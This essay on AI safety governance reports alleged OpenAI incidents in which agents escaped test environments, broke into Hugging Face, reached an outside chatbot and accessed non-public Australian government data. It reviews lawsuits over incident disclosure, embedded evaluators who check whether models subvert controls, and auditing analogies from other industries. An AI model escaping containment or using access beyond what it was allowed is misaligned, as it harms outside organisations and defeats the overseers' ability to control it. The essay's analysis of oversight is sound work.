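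One reason may be that OpenAI had too few people monitoring. The attorneys general cite press reports that it often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. But OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it knew. The Associated Press reports that it announced the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI has a worse record on the Australian case. California's complaint says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Accounts of the lawsuit don't give the date OpenAI detected the access. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the admission among several that followed the revelations about Hugging Face, so the public learned of the access at least three weeks after it happened.

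On 26 August, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and described its changes: better isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter control over model weights and more monitoring. It had also worked with outside security advisers. Its spokesman later told the Associated Press that the company had created a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals.

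A further incident on 20 September tested some of these changes. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, much faster than in July, but no system stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this account is right, OpenAI had improved its monitoring more than its ability to act on an alert. A response team needs either the authority to stop a run immediately or a system that stops it automatically.

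Disclosure is the most disputed part. California says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and a company might reasonably not announce an escape that harmed nobody. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state as saying that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it notified affected organisations, published its findings and is cooperating with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims.

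### Are there enough auditors to hire?

Only a few organisations have experience examining frontier models. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, and describes the field as small and mostly nonprofit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem is who will pay for the work.

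Money has become less scarce for at least one evaluator. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also reported two security incidents, but believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Security becomes more important as evaluators gain access to unreleased models, because a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a developer.

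Trained people are harder to add quickly. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident government examiners. METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors, so the two companies already rely on the same small organisation. There are probably enough trained people for six companies to sign contracts by 31 December, but not for six thorough audits soon afterwards.

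Accounting and cybersecurity firms could provide many more people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that these firms know how to check controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither skill automatically qualifies someone for the whole job. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest, but the point seems right. America's professional body for accountants has begun to combine the two skills in a joint service with the company AIUC. The service pairs a standard examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

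Desai warns that the Accord leaves the choice of auditor so open that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a way to make such differences visible. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to develop auditing standards, and it doesn't audit companies itself.

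*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. Higher levels require deeper access and stronger evidence, and at level 4, verification is continuous and would detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 require methods that nobody has developed yet. If the Accord's signatories adopted these levels, a customer could tell a brief check from a deep audit, although someone would still have to verify that a company had claimed the right level.

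An auditor's independence depends on its other business with the company it assesses, as well as its fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. But Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is large enough not to depend financially on Anthropic, but an unfavourable report could still damage a business it wants to keep.

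There is a similar concern about Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more.

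### What can the embedded evaluators see?

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The case for this is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Outside evaluators need to see training, internal use, the company's monitoring and how staff respond to warnings.

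Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR's team such access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and a second nonprofit, SecureBio, is also working as an evaluator. This is good progress for a pledge only a month old, though it is too early to judge whether METR's findings will change any of Anthropic's decisions.

OpenAI has provided much less than it promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Both investigations are serious, but each covers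 only part of what OpenAI does.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff and any further access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

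Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. In NPR's report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Starting with limited pilots is reasonable, but Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period.

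In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dispute makes the restrictions more worrying, because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

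OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the assessments fall short of Altman's own pledge. Outside assessors will check some of OpenAI's safeguards, and the Accord calls for little more. But the Accord's controls also cover biosecurity and chemical threats, while OpenAI's first four assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't.

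Anthropic has a better case that it has already met the 31 December deadline, because it has an outside firm under contract and a nonprofit with broad access. Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI will end in mid-January, after the deadline. As far as is publicly known, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had not named their auditors by early December, although CNA reports that they agreed to the same date.

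## What did promised safety institutions achieve in other industries?

Most of the bodies AI developers have promised are too new to judge by their results. Other industries created similar bodies after disasters or scandals, and some have existed for decades. The four cases below range from a private club to a government order.

| Body | How companies committed to it | What a company risked by failing |
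|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Utilities joined a private association | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a regulator's attention |
| Responsible Care, 1989 in the US | Chemical companies accepted it as a condition of trade association membership | Expulsion, in theory |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Clothing brands signed a contract with unions | Binding arbitration |
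| Facebook's privacy assessor (2012) and board committee (2019) | Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission | Civil penalties |

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting the government's rules was not enough. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects every American nuclear plant. By 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. It matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who understood reactors.

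An inspection at that time took five to six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team of about 20 included engineers on loan from other utilities, but nobody from the company under inspection. The inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Congress's auditors noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that the utilities took INPO seriously anyway because the public could get its electricity from coal or gas, so one more accident might close every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. The title comes from a utility's chief executive, who told his peers that each of them was a hostage of all the others.

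Each year, INPO gathered the chief executives and showed them one another's grades. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an account from Rees's book by one executive, who called this "management by embarrassment". He said those with top grades would "puff up", while those at the bottom sat uneasily through a frank discussion of their problems.

Utilities faced financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer charged highly rated plants lower premiums, and a company that left INPO could have lost its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant.

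From 1984, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, and the managers resisted. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant in 1987. An INPO panel then criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had complained for more than two years before the regulator acted, though people in the industry often cite the case as proof of INPO's power.

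The American nuclear power industry has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since that accident in 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that plants' output rose from less than half of the maximum possible in the early 1970s to about 91% in 2010, largely because plants were out of service less often. The risk of an unplanned shutdown also fell after 1979, most at the plants where it had been highest.

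The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its oversight in the same years, larger and more experienced companies took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members.

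The main criticism of INPO is its secrecy. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The public may therefore not have known about those problems.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, and Rees noticed that they were worded very cautiously because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive says discussions became more candid. But the NRC's inspectors could read INPO's reports at the plant, whereas the White House Accord gives no official the right to see an auditor's findings.

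A problem can get past two layers of inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) called it the most serious safety issue in the American industry since Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let the owner postpone a shutdown that was meant for crack inspections, and the owner and the wider industry had failed to follow up on earlier warnings.

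### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

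All the association's members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. Although the association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

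King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each facility with similar ones:

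relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size in that line of business.

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox combined the facility scores for each company and measured how the combined score changed from year to year.

The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers already, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. When a stricter test removed fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it is not strong evidence either way. These results suggest that the programme did not noticeably help and may have done some harm. In some comparisons using later plant-level data, the intensity of members' air pollution increased by 7 to 9% relative to that of non-members.

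Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. But the improvement sped up among non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led critics to focus on the companies outside it.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three general problems with self-regulation. Poor performers have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection). A member can adopt the procedures without doing the work they require (moral hazard). Every company benefits from the industry's better reputation, including those that did nothing to improve it (free riding).

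King and Lenox measured only toxic emissions, so they would have missed any reduction in accidents or improvement in emergency planning under Responsible Care. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly. But Bennear found that legally required planning reduced the releases recorded in the same federal inventory, so Responsible Care's weakness was probably the lack of enforcement, not the planning itself. The association later required outside certification, which suggests it had come to a similar view.

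### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited two of the factories, but the standard they used did not cover the building's structure.

Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Bangladesh Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* reported 200 signatories, including H&M, Primark and Adidas. The five-year contract required brands to make their suppliers accept inspections by independent engineers and repair hazards by set deadlines, and to stop doing business with suppliers that refused. Brands also had to negotiate prices that let suppliers afford the repairs. The engineers published their findings for each factory.

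Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the scheme. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision.

The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories. When the first agreement ended in May 2018, the factories had repaired roughly 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. That share later passed 90%, though many of the repairs were years late.

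In 2016, the unions brought arbitration claims against two brands. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the dispute was over whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had agreed terms with them that made the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear the claims, but ordered the parties to keep the brands' names confidential, and that both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018.

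One of the brands agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers, according to IndustriALL. Both brands kept to their settlements, and the arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018. The settlements did not establish how much a brand has to pay to make repairs affordable, and the process took two years of a five-year agreement. But the unions got money for repairs without proving that any missing inspection had injured somebody, which an outsider would find very hard to prove under the White House Accord.

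Instead of signing the Bangladesh Accord, Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The retailers controlled it, and unions had no right to take them to arbitration. In 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, a figure at least as high as the Accord's.

That makes it harder to credit the repairs to binding arbitration. Part of the explanation is that many factories supplied members of both schemes, so they had to satisfy the Bangladesh Accord's engineers too. In 2016, labour groups compared the two schemes' records on shared factories and found that the Alliance had listed some as on track when they were well behind. But a factory could also lose customers under either scheme, and its owner may have cared much more about that than about whether unions could sue H&M.

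Bangladeshi factory owners made the main objection, that foreign brands had imposed costs without paying enough of them. The government and the owners pressed for local control, and in 2020 a council of owners, brands and unions took over the inspections. Labour groups worried that inspectors would be less independent if factory owners helped run the scheme.

### Facebook under government orders

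Facebook had the strongest legal duty of the four. In 2011, the FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. Under the settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded in its report on the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Yet in December 2015, The Guardian had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was using data taken from Facebook through a personality quiz. The quiz's developer had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz but had a friend who did. Facebook told those involved to delete the data but did not warn the users.

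PwC mainly checked whether Facebook followed controls that Facebook itself had specified, and it relied partly on statements from the company's managers. If the controls on outside apps were too weak, an assessor could confirm that they were operating and still miss the problem. The White House Accord gives its auditors a similarly narrow task.

In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by failing to vet app developers properly. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and create an independent privacy committee on its board. Under the stricter terms, Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and could face criminal penalties for a false certification. The FTC gained the power to approve and remove the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what managers said.

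Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. They objected that it did little to limit the data collection that Facebook made its money from, and that it was too lenient on senior executives.

The new assessor seems to have been more thorough. In 2023, the FTC said the assessor had found numerous gaps in the privacy programme of the company, by then called Meta, and accused it of misleading parents about a messaging app for children. Meta disputed the accusations. The gaps reflect badly on Meta's programme, but the fact that the assessor reported them reflects fairly well on the revised rules.

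Meta has therefore been legally required for years to have versions of two things it promised in the White House Accord, an outside assessor and a board committee. Its experience suggests that the terms of the auditor's contract will matter more for the auditor pledge than whether the company signs that contract by 31 December.

### Structures that satisfy the law on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) explains why organisations build bodies like this and why the bodies may change little. It examines how 346 American organisations responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but did not say what an employer had to do to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules.

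Edelman called these offices symbolic structures because they showed outsiders that the employer was taking the law seriously, whether or not it changed whom it hired or promoted. An employer facing a vague law has good reason to choose a visible response, and opening an office disrupts managers much less than changing whom they hire.

Courts can then make the problem worse. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a grievance procedure or similar structure as evidence of compliance, without asking whether it worked. This meant that employers had, in effect, helped to define what the law required of them.

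California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance but doesn't define good governance. A judge who has never seen a thorough audit of a frontier model might therefore accept that a company with an auditor and a board committee has done enough, especially if its competitors have them too.

But a structure a company creates for show can still do some good. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity measures at 708 private workplaces. Making particular people responsible, through a committee or dedicated staff, led to broader gains for women and Black Americans in management than training or performance reviews did. This is mildly encouraging for the internal teams that AI developers have promised, as long as someone on the team is responsible for the results.

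### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

INPO and the Bangladesh Accord have the best records of the four. Both sent qualified people to inspect the sites, and a company that ignored a bad inspection could lose business because a regulator closed its plant or buyers left. Responsible Care had neither feature in its first decade. Facebook faced large penalties, but until 2019 its assessor could rely too heavily on what the company told it.

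INPO was helped by having few member companies, because a few dozen chief executives could meet together and remember each other's grades. The White House Accord has only six signatories, so it is even better suited to peer pressure. A small group isn't essential, though, since the Bangladesh Accord worked with 200 brands by using a contract.

Competition is a bigger problem. King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition between the nuclear utilities. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not usually lose its customers to a rival, while an AI developer that delays a model might. The developers also seem less exposed to one another's failures than the utilities were. When Anthropic listed in November, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its shares rose by a third on the first day. Investors evidently did not expect one company's failure to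 shut down the industry. A much worse accident could change that, but it would be better to have working institutions before one happens.

Outsiders can also see less of what goes wrong at AI developers. Nuclear plants count their automatic shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation, and an engineer can photograph a cracked column. AI developers have no such agreed measure, and California accuses OpenAI of leaving many incidents out of its public reports. The signatories could start with a common count of escapes from test environments, adjusted for how much testing each company does. A company that looked harder for escapes would probably find more, so its peers would have to avoid treating a high count as proof of bad management.

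No US federal agency has the legal power to license frontier developers and close them down, as the NRC does with nuclear plants. The European Commission and state attorneys general put some pressure on developers, but the White House Accord does not connect its auditors to any of them. INPO, by contrast, met the NRC regularly and alerted it to serious problems at particular plants.

Insurers could put some pressure on developers to get audited by charging audited developers less. So far, some American insurers have instead begun excluding AI-related claims from general business policies, which removes their reason to care whether a developer has an auditor. The largest developers can also afford to go without much insurance.

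Customers may be the more promising source of pressure. In Bangladesh, clothing brands signed the contract and inspected the factories that supplied them. Only the suppliers, the AI developers, have signed the White House Accord. Banks, hospitals and government departments could sign a contract promising to buy frontier models only from developers whose auditors meet a published standard and report serious failures to the customers. They would find it harder to switch suppliers than the clothing brands did, because the brands could choose among thousands of factories and there are only a handful of frontier developers. But a customer could still drop one developer without giving up AI, as long as at least one competitor had passed its audit.

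## Can people's rights ground a goal of building institutions?

The disasters at Bhopal and Rana Plaza killed thousands of people before companies set up the bodies that might have protected them. No contract or statute had required those bodies, but it is natural to think that the workers and neighbours already had a right to some protection, and that somebody should have set up the bodies for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right means that somebody should build institutions to protect it. Their debate is mostly about human rights, which people have simply as human beings, whether or not any law recognises them.

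A claim-right is a right that consists in a duty someone else owes to the right-holder. If Ben borrows £50 from Ann, she has a claim-right to repayment, and he wrongs her if he keeps the money. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave the idea its standard form in 1913. In *Beyond Claim-Rights*, the philosopher Elizabeth Kahn (2020) explains that on this model, carrying out the duty is all it takes to fulfil the right.

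Ben's duty is perfect, because it settles what he must do and for whom. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help people in need, leaves open to whom, when or how much one must give. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, illustrates both with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The killer broke a perfect duty not to attack her. The neighbours who, in Sen's telling, watched and did nothing broke an imperfect duty to consider what help they could reasonably give. (Newspapers had greatly exaggerated how many people saw the attack, but the distinction doesn't depend on the number.)

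An institutional goal is the aim of having a certain kind of institution exist and work, in this case because it would protect people's rights. A goal alone doesn't determine who must pursue it or how hard.

### From a right to an institution

The argument has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to some degree of physical security.
2. No single act by any one person secures it.
3. An institution, such as a working system of police and courts, would secure it.
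4. So someone has reason to bring that institution about.

The conclusion also requires the premise that people's rights give others a reason to help secure those rights, as well as a reason not to violate them. Much of the dispute is about this premise. The conclusion is modest, since other reasons can outweigh the reason to help, and "someone" could be anybody.

### Shue on police and courts

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue gives a strong defence of the first three steps. He defines a moral right as the basis for a justified demand that society guarantee people the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. By this definition, a woman who has never been attacked enjoys a right to security only if there are arrangements that protect her against the ordinary dangers of where she lives.

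The book's first chapter, *Security and Subsistence*, describes security as a right not to be subjected to murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault. Shue calls it basic because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without it. If thugs can beat a man up for attending a meeting, he doesn't enjoy freedom of assembly, even if the law grants it. Shue argues that minimal economic security, including adequate food and clean water, is basic for the same reason.

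Shue holds that every basic right involves three duties: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have lost it. A person needs no help to avoid assaulting his neighbours, but they are still not safe, because someone else may assault them. Protecting them takes patrols, investigators, judges, prisons and taxes to pay for them. Guaranteeing security therefore costs money, which is Shue's answer to critics who had argued that economic rights cost other people money while security only requires people to leave one another alone.

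Institutions also divide up the work. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 residents must protect all the others. Together they have 10,000 × 9,999, or nearly 100 million, separate duties, and nobody could carry out even their own 9,999. If the town hires 20 police officers, each resident has to pay some tax and each officer has to work shifts. Shue's "Mediating Duties" (1988) defends institutions because they are more efficient and because people with demanding duties towards strangers are entitled to some respite from them. Shue thinks people have indirect duties to design and create these institutions where they are missing.

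Some judges have reasoned similarly. In 1988, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for the disappearance of a student, Manfredo Velásquez. It said that states must organise their whole apparatus of government so that it can ensure people's rights. A year later, the US Supreme Court took the opposite view of the American constitution. A county's social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, but had left him in his father's care. The court held that the guarantee of due process restrains the state but does not generally oblige it to protect people from private violence. A philosopher could read the moral right to security just as narrowly, and would then reject step 1.

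P. A. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, objects that Shue's argument proves too much. Woodward argues that if people need a guarantee against every standard threat, they have a right to a world government, and others have a duty to establish one. But a world government would need coercive power, which would undermine other rights that Shue defends.

The objection applies on a smaller scale to any police force, since officers who can stop an assault can also commit one. Step 3 is therefore true only if the institution makes people safer overall, counting its own abuses. Shue can accept this by treating those abuses as another standard threat. His argument would then require courts to restrain the police, and something to restrain the courts, but most countries already try to provide both.

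### What connects the right to the duty to build?

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), supplies the missing premise by grounding duties in interests. As Marinella Capriati summarises his definition in *Human Rights* (2011), a person has a right if one of her interests is a sufficient reason to hold others to be under a duty. The duties that serve an interest can change with the circumstances, even when the interest stays the same. Raz's example is the right to political participation. The right is old, but a government's duty under it to publish proposals before acting on them arises only where a large modern bureaucracy makes the decisions. Similarly, an interest in not being attacked might require a night watch in a village and a police force in a city.

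Using Raz's definition makes step 1 harder to establish, because on his account people have a right only if their interest is strong enough to put somebody under a duty. If building a police force would demand too much of everyone, people have an interest in having one but no right to it. So before we can derive a duty from the right, we must already have shown that the interest justifies some duty.

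It is also unclear whether the duty to build institutions belongs to the original right. Shue and many human rights bodies say that the single right not to be tortured gives rise to duties not to torture, to aid victims, and to investigate and prosecute. In *The Structure of Human Rights*, William Phillips (2020) argues that each of these duties matches a separate right. His main reason is that a victim might release the state from one duty and not the others, for example by declining medical help while still wanting a prosecution, and it seems wrong to say either that she has waived her right or that she has kept it whole. If Phillips is correct, a right not to be attacked does not automatically include a right to courts, which needs its own justification. The interest in security could still provide one.

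Sen proposed a different connection in *The Right Not To Be Hungry* (1982). He defined a "metaright" to something as a right to policies that genuinely aim to make the right to that thing realisable. A country may be too poor to feed everyone this year, so a hungry citizen may have no valid claim to a meal from the state. She can still claim that the government should have a serious plan to end hunger, and she has a complaint today if it has none. Applied to security, the metaright would be a claim to policies for creating a police force and courts. This deals with step 2, because a single government can adopt such policies even though no one person can make everybody safe.

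The metaright is less useful where there is no working government. In Sen's later, broader account, anyone who could plausibly help prevent a violation must give reasonable consideration to doing so. Where a right goes unfulfilled because institutions are inadequate, this obligation can include working to improve them. Sen doesn't think people must attempt everything they have a reason to do, because nobody could.

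In *How should human rights be conceived?*, Thomas Pogge (1995) treats a human right as a right to institutions of a certain kind. On his account, a human right to something means that society ought to be organised so that all its members have secure access to it. A law against abuse may not be enough to make domestic servants secure from it. Pogge suggests that they may also need to be literate, know their rights, and have enough economic security not to be terrified of losing their jobs.

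Pogge also assigns the duty to the people who take part in imposing an unjust social order. In his view, they wrong its victims unless they do what they reasonably can to reform it. He calls this a negative duty because it derives from the duty not to impose such an order. His argument can therefore persuade someone who thinks morality forbids harm but doesn't require charity.

Pogge's approach is weakest where nobody imposes order. Capriati argues that people can have human rights even in anarchy, and that the approach can excuse outsiders who could help but don't share an institution with the victims. These objections matter less than they first seem, because nearly everyone lives under some government. Even a state without working courts is an institution, though a defective one, so its officials and more powerful citizens have something to reform.

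Pablo Gilabert addresses the objection that the institution may be impossible at present. A government with ten trained judges can't have a duty to open a hundred courts this year, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But it can open a law school, which may make the hundred courts possible in ten years. Gilabert calls duties to expand what is feasible dynamic duties. According to Stephanie Collins's *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, he also wants people to identify whose needs are unmet, who can contribute without unreasonable sacrifice, and how to set up regular schemes of mutual assistance. Where specific entitlements are not yet feasible, rights support what Gilabert calls "urgent goals of institution-building".

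This seems right, but the duty to expand what is feasible must itself be feasible. A government without the money for a law school would have to start by collecting taxes, and Kahn cites research finding that only about a quarter of countries collect them effectively.

### Rights without anyone to claim them from

Joel Feinberg thought that a right in the full sense is a valid claim against somebody. In *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), he discussed manifesto writers, who describe basic needs as human rights even where nobody can yet be said to have a duty to meet them. He called this the "manifesto sense" of the word. Feinberg sympathized with these writers and thought unmet needs deserved serious consideration. He saw calling them rights as a forceful way of saying that states should treat them as potential rights and let them guide present policy.

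So Feinberg would reject step 1 if it means that people without police already have a full claim-right to police protection. But he would accept something close to the conclusion. A need that should guide a state's policy is a good reason to aim to build an institution, even if nobody has yet broken a duty by failing to build it.

Onora O'Neill takes a stricter view in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996). She argues that advocates of universal rights to goods and services often fail to show what connects each right-holder to any particular person with an obligation. They say institutions can make the connection, but O'Neill replies, in a passage Sen quotes, that such rights "*must* be institutionalized: if they are not there is no right".

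She contrasts these rights with liberty rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, which holds against everyone with or without institutions. If a stranger hits a woman, he has wronged her, even if nobody identifies him. But if she has no police protection, it is unclear who has wronged her. Anyone could say that somebody else was supposed to protect her, or that they were busy protecting other people.

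This could make the argument circular. It derives the need for an institution from a right to security, but if O'Neill is correct, the part of that right that goes beyond being left alone exists only once an institution has assigned the duties. A police force, for example, would have to be built before anyone had the right that was supposed to justify building it. She thinks some important demands of justice are not human rights, however, so her objection still leaves some reason to build the institution.

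Sen replies that rights can correspond to imperfect duties as well as perfect ones. He also thinks O'Neill overlooks that people often campaign for new institutions because they already accept that others have an unfulfilled right. This describes campaigners well, but it doesn't quite answer O'Neill, who could say that they are really motivated by the importance of the need and have called it a right too early.

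### Replies from Ashford and Collins

Elizabeth Ashford, in *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties Imposed by Human Rights*, argues that liberty rights have the same problem. Many serious harms now result from complex causal chains involving a huge number of people, few or none of whom can be singled out as having harmed a particular victim. Suppose a thousand factories each release a little poison into a river, and only the combined amount makes the villagers downstream ill. If a right exists only where the victim can point to the one who wronged her, the villagers have no right against being poisoned, because no single factory made any of them ill.

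An institution could fix this by setting a limit for each factory, just as it could assign the duties to provide aid. Ashford concludes that both kinds of right are genuine even before anyone reforms the institutions, and that both make reform a requirement of justice.

A critic could accept Ashford's comparison and conclude that the villagers, too, have no right until someone sets the limits. That position is consistent but hard to believe. Ashford's argument is therefore quite effective against anyone who thinks that only positive rights need institutions, although it doesn't identify which factory the villagers have a complaint against.

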